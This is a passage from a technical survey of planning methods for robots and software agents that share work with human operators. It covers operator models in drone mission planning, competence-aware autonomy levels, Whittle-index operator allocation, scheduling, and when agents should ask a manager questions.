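3. Combine the two models. They move together on shared actions, such as "circle again", and separately on the rest. The combined model has around 60,000 states, far below the $10^{10}$ that PRISM can handle.
4. Write down the requirement, such as "the expected flying time is at most 500".
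5. Compute the best achievable value, for instance by value iteration, along with a strategy that achieves it. Once the strategy is fixed, no choices remain, and the combined model is a Markov chain whose probabilities give the result.

A small calculation shows how this yields a chance of success. Suppose the operator gets a good picture with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, or 0.85 on average. The probability $P_n$ of at least one good picture in $n$ attempts satisfies

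$$P_n = 0.85 + 0.15\,P_{n-1}, \qquad P_0 = 0,$$

so three attempts succeed with probability 0.997. Photographing all six waypoints, with three attempts at each, succeeds with probability 0.98. If fatigue with $f = 0.7$ affects the operator throughout, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.595 and the whole mission with only 0.66. A requirement of 0.95 is therefore provable for the fresh operator and provably out of reach for the tired one.

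Feng and colleagues give guarantees about expected time, fuel and the expected number of visits to restricted zones. They don't report chances of success like those above.

### How the operator changes the best plan

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they invented the operator's numbers in the case study, choosing values that follow known trends. One study they cite found that people on watch began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and that their response rate levelled off at 70–80% of its initial value.

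Missions took longer when the operator was less accurate, tired sooner or lost more accuracy through fatigue. Fatigue seemed to matter less than basic accuracy, and the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect. The times in the model help to explain this. Circling for another attempt takes 10 time units, while each stretch of road takes 60. At the accuracies above, a fresh operator needs an average of 0.18 extra attempts per waypoint, which adds about 2 time units, and a tired one needs 0.68, which adds about 7. The least accurate operator tested, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, needs 5.7 extra attempts even when fresh, which adds 57 units, about as much as one extra stretch of road.

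In one example, a drone has to visit three waypoints on as little fuel as possible. The best plan uses 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids restricted zones, but only 5 with an operator who picks roads through them, because the drone takes a shortcut across a zone. Each plan is optimal for its operator. Since the objective counts only fuel, the second operator's risky choices improve the plan's score and are never penalized.

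PRISM can also handle two objectives at once. On the same three waypoints, with the baseline operator, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and makes 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. Choosing between two such plans with equal probability before take-off would average 720 time units and 0.375 visits. The planner computes the full frontier of plans, where neither objective can improve without worsening the other, and the operator can choose a point on it.

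### When the operator's choices have no known probabilities

These results depend on how likely the operator is to choose each road, which is hard to measure and may change if something unexpected happens. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second model, a game between the drone and the operator. Pictures still succeed or fail by chance, but the operator may now choose any road and any angle of approach. The planner looks for the strategy that gives the best result when the operator makes the least helpful choices. According to PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, an extension called PRISM-games solves this version.

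A guarantee that holds for every possible operator can be too conservative to be useful. An operator could send the drone around the same three waypoints forever, and it would never photograph all six. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator lets the drone choose the road at a checkpoint. This probability doesn't depend on the map, so it should be easier to estimate from training records than the operator's habits at each junction.

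If the operator never delegates, the guaranteed expected time for the three-waypoint mission is around 3,500 units, compared with about 400 in the baseline model with fixed habits. More delegation shortens the guaranteed time, partly because the worst-case analysis treats every choice the operator keeps as likely to go badly.

A planner can also guard against a range of operator habits. If records showed that operators take the direct road between 40% and 70% of the time, the plan would only need to work within that range. Feng and colleagues call such a set of possible habits an admissible operating region. A region containing only one habit gives the first model, and a region containing every possible habit gives the game. They suggest finding the habit that limits performance most and collecting data on it first. The planner then assumes only that the operator's choices stay within the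 region, which is a weaker assumption than that the operator follows a plan.

### Learning how much supervision to ask for

A vehicle can also learn its operator's habits while it works. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a vehicle that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy in every state:

| Level of autonomy | The operator's part | Possible feedback |
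|---|---|---|
| None | performs the action | none |
| Verified | approves or rejects the action beforehand | approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | watches and can take over | override or no override |
| Unsupervised | takes no part | none |

An autonomy profile lists the levels that the vehicle may use for each action in each state. Some limits may be permanent, such as legal ones, while others are cautious starting points. The feedback profile, $\lambda$, gives the probability of each response. Under supervision, for example, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

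$$\lambda(\text{no override})\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $T$ describes what happens when the vehicle acts and $\tau$ describes where the operator takes it after an override. At the verified level, a rejected action leaves the state unchanged. The vehicle doesn't know $\lambda$ or $\tau$ at first and estimates them from experience. It then plans the cheapest way to its destination, counting the operator's effort as a cost. The transfer-of-control strategies in the Electric Elves made a similar trade-off, but their designers supplied the response model.

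*Competence* has a special meaning here. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines it as the least costly level for an action in a state, given perfect knowledge of the operator's feedback:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l} \, Q\bigl(s,(a,l);\lambda_H\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_H$ is the operator's true feedback profile and $Q$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ at level $l$. A system is level-optimal in a state if it operates at its competence there.

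Suppose a delivery vehicle has to drive round an obstacle but is not allowed to do so unsupervised. The operator objects to its manoeuvre with probability $q$. Manual driving costs 10. Asking first costs 3, plus 10 for manual driving if the operator refuses. Supervision costs 1, plus 20 for a sudden takeover if the operator objects. The expected costs are therefore $3 + 10q$ for asking and $1 + 20q$ for supervision. Supervision has the lowest expected cost if $q$ is below 0.2, asking if $q$ is between 0.2 and 0.7, and manual driving if $q$ is above 0.7.

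Competence in this sense depends on the operator's reactions as well as the vehicle's driving. A nervous operator who keeps interrupting safe manoeuvres lowers the vehicle's competence, while an inattentive operator who never interrupts can raise it.

The vehicle can learn about a level outside its current profile only by trying it, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to ask a person for permission first, a rule they call gated exploration. They tested the system in simulations of robot delivery and driving and integrated it with a prototype autonomous vehicle.

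### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem says that the system converges to level-optimality as it receives more and more feedback. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, restate it with these conditions:

- For each action in each state, the operator's responses are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The vehicle never stops receiving feedback on any combination of state and action.
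- It has some chance of exploring every level it can reach, until further feedback has no expected value.
- It can reach the best level from its initial autonomy profile, and the operator allows that level.

The proof first uses the law of large numbers to show that the observed frequency of each response approaches its true probability. Further feedback is then expected to add no value, a condition called $\lambda$-stationarity. With the correct probabilities, the planner computes the correct cost of every level it can use, so it chooses the one with the lowest cost.

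The theorem covers only the long run and doesn't limit the losses along the way, so it isn't a regret bound. Learning can take a while. In the obstacle example, if the operator objects 15% of the time, the vehicle needs about 200 responses for a single action in a single state before a standard 95% confidence interval excludes the 20% threshold.

### Operators whose responses change

Mahmud and colleagues point out that the 2020 model assumes a single operator who is perfectly consistent and can always rescue the vehicle. Suppose two operators share the work equally, and one objects to the manoeuvre 5% of the time and the other 50%. A vehicle that can't tell them apart will learn the average, 27.5%, and always ask first, which costs 5.75 per manoeuvre. Using supervision with the first operator and asking the second would cost 5. More data won't remove the extra cost, because the vehicle would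 still learn only the average rate.

A lasting change in how often an operator objects causes a different problem. Suppose an operator objects 5% of the time for 400 manoeuvres and then, after a near miss, 50% of the time. If the vehicle averages all past responses, its estimate will stay below 20% for another 200 manoeuvres, each costing 3 more than necessary. If the operator instead starts objecting less often, the vehicle may never detect the change. A vehicle that always asks first receives no new evidence about overrides under supervision, and the theorem allows it to stop exploring once it has learned the old probabilities.

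Mahmud and colleagues add the operators' condition to the state. Their contextual model records details such as who is on duty, whether they are busy or tired, and how good the connection is. It learns a separate feedback profile for each condition and predicts how the condition will change, so it can plan to need help when the right person is available.

In one example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 by crossing ice, or one worth 10 by a safe route. An expert operator can get it across the ice, but an apprentice will probably let it fall into the water, and each is on duty half the time. The older model treats the two as a single operator who succeeds about half the time, so the robot always takes the safe route. With the contextual model, the robot asks the expert for help on the ice and takes the safe route when the apprentice is on duty.

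In a simulated drone mission, an operator helped several drones and could be available, partly available or busy. This table leaves out a method that chose operators at random. SO-SAS is an earlier model that decides who should have control but computes each member's own policy separately:

| Model | Mission reward | Cost of operator's help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
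| SO-SAS | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| Competence-aware, 2020 | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| SO-SAS with operator costs | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Contextual, 2023 | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual model had the lowest mission reward in the table but the best total, because it used so little of the operator's time. If that time had counted for less than half as much, the basic SO-SAS model's plan would have scored higher than the contextual plan, although the contextual model would then probably have produced a different plan.

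For this table, Mahmud and colleagues gave the models the true competence in advance. When the two competence-aware models had to learn it, the contextual one reached 100% level-optimality and the older one reached 78%.

They also simulated a delivery vehicle with two remote operators. The contextual model had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, though its lead over the older model ranged from 33.1 on one route (142.9 against 176.0) to 1.0 on another (68.4 against 69.4). Both models eventually reached 100% level-optimality when the weather and time of day stayed fixed, but the older model fell as low as 70% when these conditions varied.

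The convergence theorem still holds for the contextual model, but its requirements now apply to every combination of task, action and operator condition. The drone mission has 324 task states, and three operator conditions raise the total to 972. The vehicle must also observe the operator's condition correctly. A scheduling system can show that someone is busy, but may not show that they are tired or that a manager has told them to be more careful. A change that isn't recorded in the state causes the same problem as before. The experiments don't test such changes, because the simulated operators changed only in ways that the contextual model could observe.

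### Proposals that a person may refuse

A competence-aware system models the operator's response as a probability learned from experience. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) adds an explicit model of how the operator decides. An agent proposes an action, the operator evaluates it, and the result of that evaluation determines which action is carried out. The operator may have different goals from the agent or look less far ahead.

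The rules for an exchange depend on the current level of autonomy and the operator's attention. If the agent gives advice, the operator carries out the proposed action with probability $\rho$ and otherwise does what they would have done without it. If the agent asks for authorization, it carries out the action itself once the operator agrees. If the operator's attention is too low for either, a recovery procedure can take over.

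Shekhar and colleagues prove that this model reduces to an ordinary MDP:

1. The state contains the task, the level of autonomy and the operator's attention.
2. The level, the attention and the proposal together determine which rules apply.
3. Those rules give probabilities for what happens next, which depend only on the current state and the proposal, so the process is an MDP.

Standard algorithms can then find an optimal policy for making proposals. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) had announced the same reduction, without the proofs, in a short paper, *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*. The reduction requires that the agent can observe the operator's attention and that the operator's response depends only on the state. For example, if an operator loses patience after three bad suggestions, the state must include a count of bad suggestions. The new model's advantage is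 that a designer can change how the operator evaluates proposals without rewriting the rest. Shekhar and colleagues don't claim that it can represent more than an MDP could.

They give an example with three bridges:

| Bridge | Immediate reward, operator crossing | Immediate reward, robot crossing | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150 with probability 0.99 |
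| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112 with probability 0.9 |

The operator is short-sighted and multiplies later rewards by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. Without advice, the operator takes bridge 1, worth 16.6. The robot on its own takes bridge 3, worth about 120. The robot can also advise the operator to take bridge 2, which Shekhar and colleagues value at 132 if the operator agrees. If the operator accepts with probability $\rho$, advice is worth $132\rho + 16.6(1-\rho)$, which exceeds 120 when $\rho$ is at least 0.90. Advice is worth 126 with an attentive operator who accepts 95% of the time, and 40 with a distracted one who accepts 20% of the time.

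The value of 132 combines the operator's immediate reward with the robot's discount factor. With the operator's own discount factor, bridge 2 is worth −15 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 150 = 14.7, slightly less than bridge 1, so an operator who uses that valuation has good reason to refuse. Shekhar and colleagues state that the comparison depends on the valuation they adopted. The reduction to an MDP works for any valuation, so it doesn't determine whether to use the operator's or the robot's.

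In a grid-world simulation with similar bridges, the best advice depended on the operator's attention. Near the second bridge, the chance that the operator would accept advice to cross rose from 0.47 at very low attention to 0.82 at high attention. At high attention, the optimal advice switched from moving left to crossing. Shekhar and colleagues calculated these acceptance rates from a formula and leave learning them from data to future work.

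### Degrees of delegation between software agents

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) applies graded autonomy to systems in which one agent, built on a large language model, passes subtasks to others. The degree of delegation, $\alpha$, runs from 0, where the sub-agent only makes recommendations, to 1, where it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a baseline action. Blending makes sense for dividing money between shares but is harder to interpret for a choice between two drugs.

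The method balances a safety loss, which is the share of decisions that break a given set of safety rules, against an efficiency loss, which is the cost of doing the task badly. An inner procedure looks for the delegation policy that minimizes

$$\lambda \cdot \text{safety loss} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{efficiency loss},$$

subject to a minimum probability of a safe decision in every state. Here $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the feedback profile above. An outer procedure trains a network to choose this weight for each state, and the network is supposed to raise it when risk is high.

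According to Sun's main safety theorem, a higher weight on safety gives a policy that is at least as safe in every state. But one of its assumptions is that a higher weight gives an equal or lower safety loss at the optimum, which is almost the same claim. The assumption also concerns an average over states, which can improve while some states get worse.

A weaker result holds without that assumption. If all states share one safety weight, raising it can't lower average safety. Suppose it did. The new policy would have to be efficient enough to make up for its lower safety. It would then also have been better than the old policy at the old weight, where efficiency counted for more and safety for less. That contradicts the old policy being optimal at that weight.

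Sun's further claim that the learned weight on safety rises with risk doesn't follow from the formulas. The outer procedure minimizes the same weighted sum, which is smallest when all the weight is on whichever loss can be made smaller. If the lowest achievable efficiency loss is 0.03, the procedure would put all the weight on safety in a routine state where the lowest achievable safety loss is 0.01. In a riskier state where the lowest achievable safety loss is 0.04, it would put all the weight on efficiency, although safety should get more weight there.

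Sun also states a theorem that the inner procedure converges quickly to the best policy. This is a standard result for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. But both losses here are averages over the policy's random choices, so they are linear in the probabilities of those choices and don't curve at all. Sun acknowledges that strong convexity may fail for deep neural networks, but adds that convergence was fast in practice in all three test domains. However, Sun also writes that the manuscript contains no experimental results yet.

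Sun also bounds the responsibility that any one agent in a chain can bear. Sun defines an agent's share as the authority it receives and doesn't pass on. With degrees of 0.8 and then 0.5, each of the two sub-agents has a share of 0.4. The shares add up to the first degree, here 0.8, and not to 1 as Sun states. The other 0.2 presumably stays with the agent at the top. The bound is correct but weak. For these two sub-agents it allows a share of up to 0.96, although no share can exceed the 0.8 that entered the chain. The result concerns the division of responsibility and doesn't make an unsafe decision less likely.

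The most dependable safeguard is a simple cap on $\alpha$ in high-risk states. In the planned medical test, which uses records of 58,976 intensive-care admissions, the cap is 0.70 for severely ill patients. The program reduces any higher value to 0.70, so the cap always holds if the patient's condition has been assessed correctly. But the test also counts a treatment as unsafe if it conflicts with a recorded drug allergy. Limiting $\alpha$ doesn't prevent that, so the cap alone doesn't prove that decisions meet the required probability of safety. Sun also notes that the method doesn't cover a sub-agent that receives a task safely and then carries it out unsafely.

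## One operator shared among many agents

The vehicles in the previous section mostly had an operator to themselves, so asking for help took only the operator's effort. When one person looks after many agents, helping one also keeps the others waiting. CommHG's robots learned in simulation when to query a busy operator, but nobody proved that they had learned well. Other researchers have looked for allocation rules simple enough to analyse.

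### A price for the operator's time

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh et al., 2021) models a fleet of delivery robots in a city. Each robot has a series of tasks, such as reaching the next waypoint, and may get stuck at any of them. An operator can drive one robot at a time, whether or not it is stuck, and a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps it. In the paper's simulations, each step adds a penalty of 2 for a robot in its normal state and 4 for a stuck one, plus 0.75 if an operator is helping it. The goal is to minimize the expected total penalty, with later penalties counting for slightly less.

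A robot with seven tasks can be modeled as a small MDP with 15 states: normal or stuck at each task, plus finished. But 25 such robots have about $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ joint states, so Dahiya and colleagues treat the problem as a restless bandit. In a restless bandit, a decision-maker can act on only a few processes, called arms, at a time. The other arms keep changing, as robots do when nobody is helping them. Finding the best policy for a restless bandit is PSPACE-hard in general.

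Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988:

1. Replace the rule "at most $M$ operators are busy at every step" with a limit on the average over time.
2. Enforce that limit by charging a price $\lambda$ for every step of help.
3. Once help has a price, the robots no longer affect each other, so the planner can solve a separate small MDP for each one.

For a single robot, let $\mathcal{P}(\lambda)$ be the set of states in which it does best without help at price $\lambda$. The robot is indexable if this set never loses a state as the price rises:

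$$\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{P}(\lambda_1) \subseteq \mathcal{P}(\lambda_2).$$

The Whittle index of a state $x$ is then the lowest price at which the robot is better off without help,

$$w(x) = \inf\{\lambda : x \in \mathcal{P}(\lambda)\}.$$

At each step, the $M$ operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices.

A higher price usually makes help less attractive, but it can do the opposite when a little help now prevents a fault that would later need a lot of help. The increase adds more to the total price of the later help than to that of the immediate help, so asking for help now may become the robot's better choice. The index has no clear meaning in such a case.

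Dahiya and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for indexability that a designer can check separately for each state of each robot. If the operator can drive a stuck robot on to its next waypoint, the condition always holds. If the operator can only reset the robot where it stands, the condition holds only when faults are infrequent enough and resets succeed often enough. In one of their examples, the formula requires a reset to succeed with a probability of at least 0.20 per step, although the paper prints 0.146. The condition is stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random models with a discount factor of 0.99, 940 were indexable but only 452 met the condition.

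### Two stuck robots

In the next example, unlike in that model, stuck robots can free themselves. Two robots are stuck, and one operator can help either of them. Each robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step it remains stuck.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step of getting free alone | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance per step with help | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Expected steps alone | 10 | 2.5 |
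| Expected steps with help | 2 | 1.67 |
| Steps saved | 8 | 0.83 |
| Steps saved per step of operator time | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row is also the Whittle index, if later steps count as much as earlier ones. A robot that frees itself with probability $p_0$, or $p_1$ with help, has an expected cost of $1/p_0$ alone and $(1+\lambda)/p_1$ with help at price $\lambda$. The two are equal when

$$\lambda = \frac{p_1}{p_0} - 1.$$

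Robot A has the higher index because robot B would probably get free without help, even though help succeeds more often with B. The two robots spend an expected total of 4.14 steps stuck when the operator frees A first and then helps B if needed, compared with 4.92 when the operator starts with B.

The index rule can also give the wrong order. If robot C replaces B, and C frees itself with probability 0.02, or 0.2 with help, its index is 9 and the operator helps it first. The expected total is then 9.86 steps, compared with 8.76 if the operator starts with A. The index is based on a constant value for the operator's time, which assumes that there is always other equally valuable work for the operator to do. With only two robots, both will get help soon, and it is better to finish the quick job first.

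Whittle conjectured that if the robots are indexable and the number of operators grows in proportion to the number of robots, the rule's loss per robot, compared with the optimal policy, shrinks to zero as the fleet grows. According to *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022), Weber and Weiss found a counterexample in 1990, and most later work that uses the index doesn't prove this property for its own problem. Weber and Weiss also found conditions under which the conjecture holds. According to *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017), their result applies to identical arms (here, robots) with finitely many states, when policies are measured by long-run average cost.

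The hardest condition to check is the global attractor property, which the more general result in *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) also requires. In a very large fleet, the share of robots in each state changes almost predictably, and the property requires those shares to settle at the same values wherever they start. Newer policies do not need it, according to *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024). None of these results bounds the loss for one operator with five robots on a short mission, so the index is a heuristic in that case.

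In simulations of 100 test problems with up to four robots and two operators, Dahiya and colleagues found that the index's performance stayed within 13% of the optimum. In larger fleets, it beat the simpler rules they tried, and helping stuck robots in random order did worst. Once the planner had computed the index, choosing an allocation for nine robots and three operators took about two millionths of a second, compared with 62 seconds for a method that looked two steps ahead.

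### Schedules fixed in advance

A planner can produce a timetable if the duration of every task is known exactly. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) gives each task two known durations, one for the robot working alone and one for the operator driving it. An operator who helps with a task must stay until it is finished. If the robot and the operator are not ready for a scheduled task at the same time, the first one ready waits for the other. The aim is for the last robot to finish as early as possible.

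This problem is NP-hard even with no uncertainty. Cai and colleagues prove this by converting a logic puzzle into a scheduling problem. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and at least one part of every clause must be true. Each clause becomes a robot that misses its deadline unless the operator helps with at least one of its tasks. The task for "$x$" overlaps in time with the task for "not $x$", so the operator can't help with both. All the robots can therefore meet their deadlines exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

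An exact solver took about five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Cai and colleagues also give a fast approximate method. It first adds help wherever this speeds up the slowest robot, then looks for gaps in which the operator is waiting for another robot. Helping that robot earlier can close the gap and free the operator sooner. In tests on randomly generated problems with up to four robots and 11 tasks each, over 90% of the method's timetables were within 5% of the optimum. Without help, the missions took 21% longer than the optimum on average. Cai and colleagues prove no bound on the method's error.

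A timetable also depends heavily on the operator keeping to it. If the operator is late for one task, that robot waits, and every later appointment may slip. *Online Scheduling of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams with Uncertain Robot Capabilities* (Cai, 2023) addresses uncertainty about the robots. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell) gives an approximation algorithm for choosing which robots a supervisor should assist, and in what order, when the environment is uncertain.

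### Learning how good the operator is

Both the index and the timetable require an estimate of how well the operator performs. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) treats the operator's skill as a hidden number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The chance of success on each task is a known function of $\theta$, such as $0.1 + 0.9\theta$. The robots share a belief about $\theta$ and update it by Bayes' rule whenever the operator attempts a task.

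At each step, every robot calculates how much better it expects to do with the operator than alone and submits the difference as a bid. The operator helps the highest positive bidder. But a robot that bids only on its own expected gain ignores what the other robots could learn from watching. Suppose all values of $\theta$ are equally likely at first. The operator succeeds with probability $0.1 + 0.9\theta$ on robot 1's minor task and with probability $0.05 + 0.8\theta$ on robot 2's important task. Robot 2 would succeed alone with probability 0.4.

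Before any evidence, the operator's estimated chance of succeeding at the important task is 0.45, so robot 2 should hand it over. If the operator first tries the minor task and succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.56. If the operator fails, it drops to 0.32, and robot 2 should keep the important task. Watching the first attempt therefore raises the expected chance of success on the important task from 0.45 to 0.49. Robot 1 gains nothing from this increase, so its bid doesn't include it.

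Costen and colleagues correct for this with a bonus for any action that is expected to reduce the variance of the belief about $\theta$. In the example, one attempt at the minor task reduces the variance by 27% on average. The bonus is only a substitute for the true value of the information. In a test with two robots, the bids did as well as a search over the full joint problem when the bonus had a weight of 0.4 to 0.6. When the bonus was too small, the team learned too little, and when it was too large, the team used too much of the operator's time on learning. Computing the bids took two minutes per decision, compared with more than ten for the joint search.

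In a navigation test with four robots, the bidding method performed better than the method of Dahiya and colleagues, which needs known success rates and doesn't learn. The bidding method averaged −132 per robot, compared with −200. The comparison shows that relying on a fixed estimate of an operator's skill can worsen performance. It gives no guarantee for the bidding method, because each robot plans only a short way ahead and as if the operator were always available to it.

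The operator's skill also stays fixed throughout a run. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, an earlier paper by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, includes hidden factors such as fatigue, but its model has only one robot. The 2024 paper leaves changes in performance during a shared mission to future work. If an operator held back effort for private reasons, a planner of this kind would also mistake that for a lack of skill.

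### When an agent should ask a question

Software agents often need a piece of information more than they need someone to take control. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider a manager who has delegated several purchases, each to its own agent. Every agent is missing one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, carry on while the question is pending, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The manager is available in each period with probability $a$ and, when available, answers at most one question.

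The requirement is in the records with probability $p$, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k},$$

which falls as the failures add up. The planner minimizes the sum of four costs: $w$ for every period a task is unfinished, $c$ for each search, $\kappa$ for each question sent and $\eta$ for each answer.

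The first theorem concerns one agent that has nothing left to do except find its requirement. An optimal policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for sending the question and one for giving up the search while the question is pending. In the second case, another search is better than waiting exactly when

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

The left side is the chance that a search succeeds times what success would save, which is the cost of an answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. Suppose the manager is available half the time, an answer and a period of delay cost 1 each, and a search costs 0.1. Suppose also that the records hold the requirement with probability 0.6 and that, if they do, each search finds it half the time. The agent should then stop searching after five failures. It should first ask the manager at once if $\kappa$ is at most 1.5, but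 after three failures if $\kappa$ is 8.

The second theorem is more surprising, because having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. Let $w$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ all be 1, with $c = 0.1$, $a = p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that one search settles whether the records hold the answer. The expected costs are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
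| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search, since it would otherwise wait. An agent with work left should ask first, because it can do that work while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay it. When the agent asks first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the total cost still falls. The cost falls only because the agent can search after asking and withdraw its question. Without that option, the best plan is to search first, with a total cost of 3.60. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

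### Why no ranking works for every set of questions

Scerri and colleagues left open how the Fridays in the Electric Elves should allow for each other's questions. Wang and colleagues prove that in their model no rule that scores each task separately can always pick the right question to answer next. The score may use everything about the task itself, as well as $a$ and $\eta$, but nothing about the other tasks. Their proof is an example with three tasks and a manager who is always available. Task A is urgent, and a search will probably find its requirement. Task B is less urgent, and a search will probably fail. Task C is the least urgent, and only the manager can resolve it. The lowest expected costs after each first choice are:

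| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | not present |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only tasks A and B are waiting, the manager should handle A first. If task C is also waiting, the manager should handle B first, because A's agent can probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so ranking tasks by a fixed score will put them in the wrong order in one of the two.

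Wang and colleagues therefore look at pairs. They compute the optimal cost $V_i$ of each task with the manager to itself and the optimal cost $V_{ij}$ of each pair that shares the manager. The difference,

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j,$$

is what the two tasks cost each other by sharing. Suppose the manager is available half the time, both tasks are waiting only for an answer, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The cheaper one goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so $\Delta_{ij} = 2$. The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) adds up all the single costs and all the pair costs to estimate the future cost of any situation, then chooses the best next step according to that estimate.

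PCP is exactly optimal when at most two requirements are still missing. When no search can succeed any more, its cost is at most twice the optimum. The argument compares it with two lower bounds:

1. Some costs are unavoidable, such as the fees for the remaining questions and answers. Call these $K$.
2. Each unresolved task must also pay for the time its remaining work takes, or for one period if no work is left. Call the total $B$. The optimum is at least $K + B$.
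3. Even if all the work were done, the tasks would have to queue for the manager. Call the lowest possible cost of that queue $Q$. The optimum is also at least $K + Q$.
4. PCP never costs more than $K + B + Q$, and that is at most the sum of the two lower bounds.

Searches can still succeed, but PCP has no such general guarantee. Wang and colleagues give a test that certifies a bound for a particular set of tasks, but it takes about as much computation as finding the optimal plan.

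On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, PCP's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Always asking, with the most urgent question first, was 31% above the optimum on average. A version of PCP that ignored pair costs was only 1.2% above the optimum, so most of the gain in small teams comes from planning each task well. Accounting for pair costs mattered more in larger teams, where it reduced the cost by 12% with 48 tasks. But when the estimate of the manager's availability was 0.2 too low, PCP did worse on average than the version without pair costs, and its largest loss reached 10%.

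Wang and colleagues then had a large language model carry out simulated purchases in groups of four. The agents completed every step correctly, so the policies differed only in when they searched and asked. PCP clearly beat the version without pair costs only when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were costly. In that case it saved 11% on average, close to the 9% the planning model predicted, but the saving varied widely across the ten groups.

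The saving in that setting comes from shortening the queue for all the waiting tasks. A search costs 1.5 and succeeds with probability 0.24. A success saves the agent an average wait of four periods and the 0.5 cost of an answer, so the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 to that agent, and an agent that considers only itself won't search. But if four tasks are waiting for answers, removing one from the queue saves them 16 periods in total, and the search is worth 0.24 × 16.5 = 3.96. The manager in this experiment was a script that returned the correct answer whenever its turn came.

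### Operators with their own view

All these planners assume that the operator will help the robot or answer the question that the planner selects, and that being asked doesn't change how the operator responds later. Studies with people give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), a robot interrupted people to learn about their task. Their performance on a second task fell only slightly, but they found the interrupting robot significantly less helpful. A designer who set $\kappa$ from lost performance would therefore choose a low value, even though asking the people might have led to a high one. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), participants could ignore a robot that kept returning for help, and some did. Those who responded quickly were interrupted more, which gives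 an operator who notices this a reason to answer more slowly.

Even a small change of this kind can change which plan is better. In the example with one period of other work, asking first costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.60 if the manager is available half the time under both plans. If the extra questions reduce the manager's availability below 0.477, asking first becomes the worse plan. The proof that asking first is optimal doesn't cover this case, because $a$ is a constant in the model.

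Tiredness causes a related problem for the Whittle index. The separation into one small MDP per robot requires that the robots affect each other only through the limit on operators, which isn't true if an hour spent on one robot makes the operator less able to help the next. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) matches each robot failure to the operator best able to fix it while keeping the workload balanced, but the planner still decides what counts as balanced.

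Operators also have habits about when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. The index rule may send an expert to a robot that isn't stuck yet, and the expert may think this is a waste of time and go elsewhere. The robots' simulated results then no longer apply. In the example with robots A and B, an operator who insists on starting with B adds 0.77 steps to the expected total.

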